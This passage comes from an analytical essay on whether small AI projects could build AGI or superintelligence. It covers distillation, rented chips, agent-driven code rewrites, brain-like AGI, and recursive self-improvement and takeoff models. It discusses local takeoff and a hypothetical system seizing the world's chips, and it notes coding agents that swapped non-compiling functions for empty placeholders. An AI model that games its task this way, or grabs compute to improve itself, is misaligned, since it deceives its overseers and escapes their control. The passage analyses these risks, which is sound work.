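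A project can also get these savings from a model without open weights, by buying its answers and training on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its student models. A small project can do the same on a smaller scale until the provider notices and closes its account.

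To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs reinforcement learning as well as copied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The project has to build those tasks, write software to check the results and pay for the attempts. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), which can copy a great deal, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A low price for the final run is therefore a poor guide to what a new team would spend to produce the same model.

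### Rented chips

Cloud companies let a small project do all this without buying any hardware. At $3 per chip-hour, $10,000 pays for eight H100s for about 17 days. That is plenty to fine-tune a mid-sized model or run a few rounds of distillation.

A thousand rented chips are far too few for a frontier training run. At the same rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million and take those chips about eight years. Renting therefore removes the upfront cost of hardware but doesn't narrow the gap in total compute. The cloud company also knows who its customer is and can end the contract.

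### What AI agents let a few people do

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, testing it and fixing what fails. Agents could make up for a shortage of staff on a small project, and two large software projects in 2026 give some idea of how much.

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the process. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to match patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for mistakes in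 it, and another applied the corrections.

The first full draft didn't work, and at one point the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Sumner had to step in several times when agents disrupted each other's work by running commands that affected shared files, or replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He mostly responded by changing the agents' instructions instead of the code. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's entire existing test suite on all six platforms.

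Sumner puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at list prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the job. That is $55,000 per engineer-year, which is cheap, but the time saved matters more. A project with $1 million could pay for six jobs of this size. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed.

GitHub's project was larger and slower. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust, and Toub (2026) reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the result was 800,000 lines of production code. The work took about 14.5 weeks and was merged in 128 separate sets of changes, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub writes, in a passage quoted in Downie's *Making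 the migration affordable* (2026), that a single developer did most of what would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in AI use, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). They left out the rest of the team, who kept adding features to the software during the migration.

Both cases are good evidence that a few people can now do engineering work that used to require a team, but much weaker evidence about AGI research. In each case the agents had a working program to copy. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, so the agents could tell when they had made a mistake. Someone trying to invent a new kind of AI has no finished version to compare with. Agents should help more with the routine parts of the research, such as preparing data or making training code run faster, where a computer can measure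 whether a change has worked.

Sumner also had unusual access. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet public. An independent team would have had to wait for the release or use a weaker model. Open models have become more useful, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

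### The slipstream effect

Published models and rented agents give small projects access to abilities that AI already has. Frontier progress could also make it cheaper for small projects to train their own models. Kembery calls this possibility the "slipstream effect", by analogy with a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Frontier developers train larger models, which become good enough to do AI research and find more efficient algorithms. These algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, including dangerous ones, and so make smaller training runs more powerful.

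If the compute needed for some capability halves every 8.4 months, it falls a hundredfold in 4.7 years. If AI researchers doubled that pace, the same reduction would take 2.3 years. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute would then stop covering that capability in half the time.

Kembery has doubts about the idea. Efficiency might hit a ceiling that nobody can predict, and better frontier models might make small ones less commercially attractive, so that fewer people build them.

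The effect also requires the new methods to spread, which they often do. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design got fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, using 64 chips for four weeks. Its model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

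Agents might let small projects get around secrecy. A project that can't find out how a frontier developer improved its training could use a strong agent to look for the same improvement. I expect this to matter more as agents get better at research. But the leaders can run far more copies of the same agents and use them before anyone else. So even a strong slipstream effect probably wouldn't help small projects overtake the leaders, though it would bring dangerous capabilities within the small projects' reach sooner.

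### What followers can't control

A project that depends on other people's models also inherits their limits. Epoch AI considers several ways to compete with less compute, but only finding new methods faster than the leaders could put a follower ahead. Distillation and copying mainly help a follower catch up, although catching up may make it easier to get ahead later. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It makes an exception for coding, where public code and automatic checking should let open models stay close behind.

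Companies could also stop releasing open models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 in favour of releasing Meta's models openly, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next one closed. It then said it would "eventually" publish open versions. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Governments could restrict open models too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Baidu, however, switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success.

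Nobody can take back weights that are already public, so if open releases stopped, small projects would keep the models they had but fall behind as fast as closed models improved. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are about 4.4 months behind, which means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If open releases stopped for a year and the closed trend continued, closed models would handle tasks about eight times as long.

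Access to closed models can disappear much faster. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that after the rewrite, the US government imposed export controls that made Fable unavailable for a time. A small project that had planned its work around Fable would have had to stop or switch to a weaker model. Frontier developers can also limit their best models to selected customers or internal use, which would cut off the agents and the training examples at the same time.

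Small projects that build on published models can still be dangerous, because each new release raises the limit on what they can build. If a published model is close to having some dangerous ability, a team with a few thousand dollars may be able to add it. But a project that relies on published models will normally reach AGI only after a larger developer has come close to building it, and that developer is likely to be months ahead. To reach AGI first, a small project would need a method that the leading developers don't have.

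## Could a small team discover a much cheaper design?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a much cheaper design exists and expects a small group to find it. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human brain learns far more efficiently than language models do, and that whoever reinvents its method will need little hardware and little further work to build superintelligence. He calls AI that uses this method "brain-like AGI" and guessed in 2025 that it was probably 5 to 25 years away.

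If he is right, we can learn little about small projects from the lags calculated so far, because those calculations are based on the assumption that everyone is building the same kind of system.

### The argument from the brain

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning method, starting from random connections. People with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. The instructions for building the brain fit in the genome's roughly 750 megabytes, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. So a fairly compact method must exist that can learn almost anything, though nobody has worked out what it is.

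Byrnes also thinks that language models lack this method and that no amount of scaling will supply it. In 2025, he gave the example that people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, while no AI could do so without human help. In his view, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not far past it. People can manage without anyone to imitate. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created a new one, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

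Modern language models also learn by reinforcement, so in the summer of 2026 Byrnes tried to show that this adds little. Suppose an untrained model has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task, imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation then doubles the success rate about 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it only about 10 more times. Byrnes made these numbers up, and he accepts that the last ten doublings make the model useful.

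The other two premises concern how much hardware and research would be needed. Byrnes guesses that about one consumer graphics card would be enough to train AGI of human level and speed from scratch, and to run it. He bases this on his views about which computations the brain performs, and many neuroscientists would dispute those views. He also thinks that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years.

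He gives such a low figure because he thinks most of the hard work on a system that learns for itself comes before it looks useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but little more is needed to take it far beyond any human.

A team of fifteen could do thirty person-years of work in two years, and would count as small-medium in Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey. Since training would be so cheap, the team wouldn't need investors or a product, and outsiders might see nothing unusual until the end. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence.

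Byrnes's estimate of thirty person-years excludes the search for the method. He starts counting when the new approach first does something impressive, and he acknowledges that reaching that point takes a lot of work. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, without success. A small team would therefore have to discover something that a large field has failed to find, or be lucky enough to make the last discovery needed after others have made the rest.

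The brain is good evidence that a compact general learning method exists, but it is less clear that language models lack it. One reader of Byrnes's essay quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader pointed out that several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match the Transformer without substantially beating it. We would expect this if design matters less than scale. But another reader replied that all these designs could share the same flaw.

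A third possibility is that language models already do roughly what the cortex does but lack something that other parts of the brain provide. AGI would then be a language model with some extra parts, and the developers with the best language models would have a large head start.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the small group

The idea that a small group would build AGI first is much older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed it in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson and elsewhere. In his scenario, the group's program takes off by recursive self-improvement, meaning that it does the research that makes the next version more capable. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff even without this, because he thinks the basic method would be enough.

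Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued against this picture for years. One of his arguments is that a much better way of building AI, if it were within reach, would be worth an enormous amount of money, and people rarely leave such opportunities alone for long. Byrnes concedes that exceptions are rare but lists a few, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had still not proved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize.

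Suitcases and baseball bats are weak examples, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. Byrnes gives a better one, the nuclear chain reaction, which nobody could produce until physicists understood the nucleus. A cheaper kind of AI may also depend on basic science that hasn't been done yet. However, the nuclear example only partly supports the idea that a small group could succeed. Two chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, but building the bomb took a government programme with over 100,000 workers. A small team that finds the key idea keeps its advantage only if the rest of the work also takes few people and little money.

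Christiano also argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse but still very valuable, and the world will change in response. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic applied this argument to brain-like AGI. The first version would be so inefficient that it would work only on a very large cluster of chips, and its developers would probably combine it with language models. The critic expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with such a system more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

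Byrnes replied that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would notice it or pay for it. The dispute depends on whether parts of the brain's method are useful on their own. Another commenter argued that they must be, because evolution works by small steps and keeps a change only if it helps. If the method consists of twenty separate innovations, a project that has found five of them should already have useful results, and finding the rest could take a long time.

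A third commenter answers this well. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. People who reverse-engineer the brain could likewise find its parts in any order. So evolution's gradual path doesn't guarantee that researchers will progress gradually, though it does suggest that they could find a gradual path if they looked for one.

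Go programs give some idea of how much more compute it takes to go from human level to far beyond it. The critic estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing strength. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above it. Crossing that gap would take around 30 to 300 times as much compute. A project that could train a human-level system for $10,000 would then need $300,000 to $3 million to train a strongly superhuman one.

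But the critic expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute in practice, around the point where AI matches the best humans. At that rate, closing the whole gap would take about 38,000 times the compute, and the $10,000 project would cost about $380 million. A small team could then build something like a very capable person but lack the money to build superintelligence, which a richer team would build instead.

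Byrnes has also compared language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that overtook them. As the critic pointed out, this comparison doesn't fit a small group very well. The older programs were strong before AlphaGo, which suggests language models would do a lot of human work before anything replaced them. And DeepMind belonged to Google by then, so it had far more computing power than a small project could afford.

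### How much compute a brain-like system would need

The number of people who could build such a system depends mostly on its training compute. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, and that this much compute would have cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At $3 per hour for each H100 chip, running at 40% of peak speed, the cost is about $625,000, so the commenter must have assumed cheaper or faster computing.

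A good gaming card might perform 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, 3 × 10²³ operations would take about 95 years on a single card, or two weeks on about 2,500 cards. If the lifetime estimate is right, nobody will train a human-level system from scratch on a single card of that speed, but a project with a few hundred thousand dollars could rent enough chips to train one.

Byrnes's estimate is much lower. He says the next paradigm could use 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He also expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for training runs of a couple of weeks. Ten H100s can do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, a sixtieth of the lifetime estimate.

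The table compares these figures with the critic's suggestion that early versions might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. The costs are based on the $3 chip price, and the last column is a rough guess.

| Estimate of training compute | FLOP | Time on one gaming card | Cards needed to finish in two weeks | Cost on rented H100s | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s for two weeks (Byrnes) | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years | 40 | $10,000 | Many individuals |
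| A thousandth of GPT-4 (Byrnes) | 2 × 10²² | 6 years | 165 | $42,000 | Most start-ups and university groups |
| A human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 95 years | 2,500 | $625,000 | Funded start-ups and larger university groups |
| 1,000 human lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ | 95,000 years | 2.5 million | $625 million | Frontier developers and some governments |

Byrnes's figure of "tens of thousands" of capable actors is plausible for the first two rows and perhaps for the third. For the last row, the number might be one or two dozen. All four rows assume that the brain is a good guide to what AI needs, so the number of actors is extremely uncertain even if Byrnes is right about the cortex.

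Each cost is for one successful run. A team that needed a hundred full-scale attempts would spend $1 million at the first row's cost and over $60 million at the third's. Byrnes expects researchers to do most of the work with toy models, which cost far less, but someone still has to check that the method works at full scale.

Costs would also fall over time. The commenter with the lifetime estimate expected the price to drop from $200,000 to about $30,000 in five years, halving every 22 months. That rate is close to the recent trend in chip prices, and the forecast doesn't include any improvement in the method.

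If the first working version costs as much as the last row, small projects have to wait for it to become 1,000 times more efficient. This would take three years at the tenfold yearly improvement that Ho guesses for language models, or seven years if the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. Efficiency would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year for this to happen within Byrnes's two years. That might be possible in a new field with many easy improvements left, especially if 100,000 papers about the brain suddenly became useful, as Byrnes predicts. Even then, the richest developers would have a working system first.

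Learning within one lifetime may also be the wrong comparison. A newborn brain already contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and another commenter asked why the estimate should ignore them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological estimates of AI's compute needs put evolution's total at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, far beyond what any project could use. The first commenter replied that evolution is extremely inefficient. That is surely true, but a small project would still need another way to get the starting design that evolution found. The first commenter put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20% if progress with language models fizzled out.

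Arithmetic may also be the wrong thing to count. The brain has a huge number of connections, and graphics cards are much better at arithmetic than at moving data between distant parts of a network. One commenter thinks this rules out a dangerous system on one or two cards, and suggests that matching the brain's traffic would take 5,000 modern chips. The commenter got that number from a chatbot and hadn't checked it, so only the general point deserves much weight. If that point is right, the figures in the table are too low.

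### What very small models can do

Some very small models already beat much larger ones on particular tests. ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters. It produces an initial answer, then improves it by passing it repeatedly through the same two-layer network.

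The model solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. DeepSeek-R1, with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, solved about 16% and 1%. Training the tiny model took four H100s about three days, which would cost under $900 at $3 per chip-hour. So one person with a good idea and a very small budget can beat a frontier-scale model on a test researchers care about.

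This doesn't show that the model has found a general way to learn. Its training data included the example grids from the test puzzles, along with many altered copies of them. It can't solve a new kind of puzzle without further training, and it has no language or knowledge of the world. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, studied a similar earlier model and found that most of its performance came from training on the test puzzles' own examples, while training on other puzzles helped much less. Large language models had passed 50% on the harder version of the test by the end of 2025, and they can also do many other tasks.

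A brain-like system would have to use one method to learn thousands of unrelated skills. The Tiny Recursive Model is more like AlphaFold, and such narrow models are only weak evidence about whether AGI could be built cheaply.

The lack of a more general small model is also weak evidence against Byrnes, because he predicts that the new paradigm will look like a niche research topic until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. This may be true, but it means that the world could look the same for a long time whether he is right or wrong.

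### Language models as researchers

A small team's chance of finding the method first depends partly on how much language models can help with the search. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the models would probably be useful, but only in the way search engines and programming libraries are. He didn't expect them to become independent researchers.

Evidence from 2026 counts against that prediction, at least in mathematics. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was surprised that Claude had solved an open problem on which he had spent several weeks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a language model from OpenAI then resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, and that the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

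On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the right version of the full problem. Near the end, he says, Claude got ahead of him and suggested steps that amazed him.

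The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate machine checks, including one with an independently written checker, found no errors.

Few people expected this so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Williams notes that a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. After forecasts this far off, it would be unwise to rely on anyone's confident claims, including Byrnes's, about what language models will never discover.

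Byrnes had used the hypothesis to argue against Christiano that a valuable result can stay out of reach for a long time even when everyone wants it. That remains true, since the proof took 167 years. But the person who proved it worked for one of the richest AI developers and used its model. If the secret of the cortex is a similar kind of problem, this is a reason to expect a frontier developer to solve it.

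There may be a second proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. If the proof is correct, one person without AI will have reached the same goal at about the same time as Anthropic, which would considerably strengthen the case for small groups.

Byrnes also argued that an idea can be very hard to find and still be simple once found. The Riemann proof doesn't yet settle this. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within a week, and Alpöge expects further simplification. But 76,000 lines is still very long, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them outright, including some that the main argument depends on.

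### Has 2026 changed Byrnes's mind?

Early in 2026, Byrnes withdrew his statement that language models would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some ways and still never match the brain in others. He also said that they could probably do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess in advance.

He still thinks they can't build new concepts on top of other new concepts over long periods, as people do. He argued in the summer that mathematicians can absorb AI proofs fairly quickly because the proofs rely on ideas that people already have. Humanity built modern number theory from almost nothing over about 200 years. He thinks a system can match that only if it keeps changing its own parameters as it learns.

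The Riemann proof is a harder case for Tao than the results he was discussing earlier. He said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution probably needs a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. If mathematicians find such ideas in the proof and trace them to Claude, it will be much harder to argue that language models only make small changes to what people already know. Even so, a few months of work on one problem is much less than building a new field over generations.

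On 4 December, two weeks after the announcement, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) described the same main threat as before, with only minor updates. Byrnes still thinks that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He has admitted that he finds it hard to turn the supposed limit of language models into concrete predictions about what future models won't do. This is a serious weakness in his argument, because each new achievement can count as something that didn't need the cortex's algorithm.

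Like Byrnes, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks human-like intelligence will need a new approach, according to *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), Brown University's report on his April 2026 lecture. Ben Goertzel's Hyperon project is also built around an alternative design. But a replacement for language models wouldn't necessarily run on a gaming card, and the evidence for such a low cost is weaker than the evidence that a new approach is needed.

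Success in mathematics may not carry over to the search for a new kind of AI. Williams says the skill behind the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A new learning method is also much harder to check than a proof in Lean or a translated program. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method looks useless until it is nearly complete, AI agents that keep whatever scores best in small experiments might discard it.

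If language models turn out to be good at this kind of research, the leaders again have the advantage, since they can run the most copies. Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares who finds the new paradigm, since he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. For small projects, who finds it matters a lot at first, because a frontier developer that found a cheap method could use it on a hundred thousand chips before anyone else had heard of it.

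The difference might not last. The critic who disputed Byrnes's timeline thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of how today's language models work, and a guide to the core of a brain-like method might not need to be any longer. Keeping such a method secret would be much harder than guarding a data centre. If the training run cost $10,000, or even $625,000, any small team that obtained the guide could try to build its own version.

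## Can a system improve itself with little computing power?

If a small project's AI could improve itself by doing AI research (recursive self-improvement), the project might keep advancing without more staff, money or hardware. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" was bound to follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the explosion might not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of something the AI can't supply.

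Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list three ways in which AI could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. Someone could discover how to run AGI on much less hardware, which is roughly what Byrnes expects and would need no self-improvement. AI could design faster chips, which would run the AI that designs the next ones. Or AI could improve its own software at an increasing pace. A small project has no chip factory, so its system could improve itself only through software.

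### Bostrom's ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of such a process as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard this is to do, so when recalcitrance is high, a lot of effort produces little improvement. People supply all the effort at first, but the system may eventually supply most of it. From then on, the effort increases as the system becomes more intelligent.

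Suppose the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and I approaches infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises with the square of I, each doubling takes four times as long as the last. A system could therefore do all of its own research and still improve more and more slowly.

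Bostrom thought a system near human level might be easy to improve. A single missing insight might be holding it back, or it might learn to read well and then learn from whole libraries. It could also run more copies of itself on spare hardware, but a small project has little to spare unless its system needs very little hardware to run.

### The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. Both expected AI to change the world enormously, but they disagreed about local takeoff, in which one project's system pulls far ahead of everyone else's in a short time. Yudkowsky thought a small team could start one, and that it might take weeks or even hours. Hanson thought a local takeoff was very unlikely.

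Yudkowsky, like Byrnes later, argued from the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people. He took it as a sign that modest changes in design can have huge effects, and saw no reason why this should stop at human level. He also pointed out that progress had given engineers far better computers than their grandparents had, but had never improved their brains. An AI that could redesign itself would remove that limit.

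He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team stacked layers of uranium and graphite, the reaction kept dying out until each neutron produced, on average, slightly more than one new neutron (about 1.0006). Then the reaction grew by itself. Self-improving AI might also do nothing dramatic until each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement.

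Hanson relied on economic history. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. He thought AI might start a new era in which it doubled every few weeks or months. But no single farm or factory took over the world in the earlier transitions, because the new methods spread. He thought that ability consists of many small pieces of knowledge, and that any one group can produce only a few of them and has to get the rest from others.

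He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. Real companies already do something like this, as when chip makers use computers to design chips. Their customers, suppliers and rivals soon share the benefits, so each company grows along with everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that such a company still depends on human brains, which don't improve. He also doubted that AIs with different internal designs could exchange improvements as easily as companies trade parts.

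The closest thing to a test case at the time was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It could change its own rules of thumb, including the ones it used to find new rules. With Lenat's help, it won a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982. After that, its improvements tapered off. In terms of the reactor analogy, each improvement led, on average, to fewer than one more.

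### What later events say

Hanson's view of who would lead has held up better so far than Yudkowsky's. No small team has pulled ahead of everyone else, the leading companies have stayed fairly close together, and open models follow within months. Language models also get most of their ability from the writing of millions of people, which fits Hanson's picture of many small pieces of knowledge. But a single general design, the Transformer, can absorb nearly all of that knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have expected. He was also right to doubt that projects would share everything, since frontier developers now keep many of their methods secret.

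In 2017 Yudkowsky counted DeepMind's Go programs as evidence for his side, because they went from knowing only the rules to beating everyone within days. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes this. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. Go is also simple enough that a small network can perfectly predict what follows from each move, which nobody can do with the real world. AlphaZero shows that a system can improve quickly without human examples, but it doesn't show that a project with few resources could build a general system this way.

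The same essay estimates how fast self-improvement could go if every round required a new training run. It dates from the GPT-4 era and assumes that human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that each further level takes ten times as much as the one before. The world then had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human level took 10²⁶ FLOP, a system that seized all those chips would still need ten days to reach the next level.

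A small project would be far slower. A thousand rented H100s can do about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day at 40% of their peak speed. If reaching human level took 10²⁴ FLOP, they would take a month to get there and then almost ten months to reach the next level, at a cost of about $21 million. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level would take 79 years.

However, these figures depend on the assumption that a better system always needs more compute. A system might find a more efficient way to train, or improve itself with brief further training. According to the essay, sudden, very large gains in efficiency are unlikely because evolution and human researchers keep arriving at similar solutions. Even without a sudden gain, many small ones could build on each other.

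### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard equation for technologies that improve through research, and it can describe these smaller gains:

g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software and g is its growth rate. R is the research input (the total amount of research work), and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the input only doubles the growth rate, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

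When people do the research and their number stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose AI does all of it. Better software allows a computer to do more research, so R = A·C, where C is the amount of compute. Substituting this into the equation gives

g = θ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if β is greater. The amount of compute doesn't affect which of these happens, so in this model growth can accelerate in a project of any size.

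But compute affects the speed. With λ = 0.5, a project with a thousandth of the compute improves its software about 32 (√1,000) times more slowly. The table compares it with a large developer, assuming that both start with the same software and that the large developer's software initially improves at about the 2024 rate, doubling in a little over eight months.

| β (with λ = 0.5) | Growth over time | Large developer: first doubling | Large developer: 100-fold gain | Small project: first doubling | Small project: 100-fold gain |
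|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Speeds up | 8.0 months | 3.7 years | 21 years | 117 years |
| 0.5 | Steady | 8.3 months | 4.6 years | 22 years | 146 years |
| 0.6 | Slows down | 8.6 months | 5.8 years | 23 years | 185 years |

In the first row, the large developer's software improves without limit after ten years, though real software would hit some ceiling before then. The small project would take 316 years to reach the same point. It would need software 10¹⁵ times better to grow as fast as the large developer does at the start, or 1,000 times better even if ideas never got harder to find.

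The slowdown depends on λ. With a thousandth of the compute, growth would be 5.6 times slower if λ were 0.25 and a thousand times slower if λ were 1. A new design could also speed up growth by making many easy improvements available at once.

Researchers have tried to measure something close to the condition λ > β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the ratio λ/β by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. Both roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at about 1, the boundary of the condition.

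Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates a similar figure, 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. However, he finds it implausible that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, as R = A·C implies. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore adds a second condition, that AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, and fast enough that the tasks only people can do don't limit overall progress.

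His central estimates meet both conditions, but self-sustaining acceleration happens in only 49% of his simulations. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for most of the uncertainty he can explain. Acceleration never happens in the simulations that use the slowest fifth of his estimates for that pace, and it happens in 85% of those that use the fastest fifth.

His model also shows how a shortage of compute limits the value of a very capable AI. Suppose a project has ten researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of two more. Once the AI can do a sixth of the research tasks, learning to do the others adds no capacity, because there isn't enough compute to do them all. The project has the research capacity of twelve people until its software becomes more efficient. If Byrnes is right that a human-level AI could run on one gaming card, forty cards would give the same team the capacity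 of fifty people.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

So far, the model has treated research as thinking. AI researchers also need to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute however clever they are. A common formula combines the two inputs:

R = [aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

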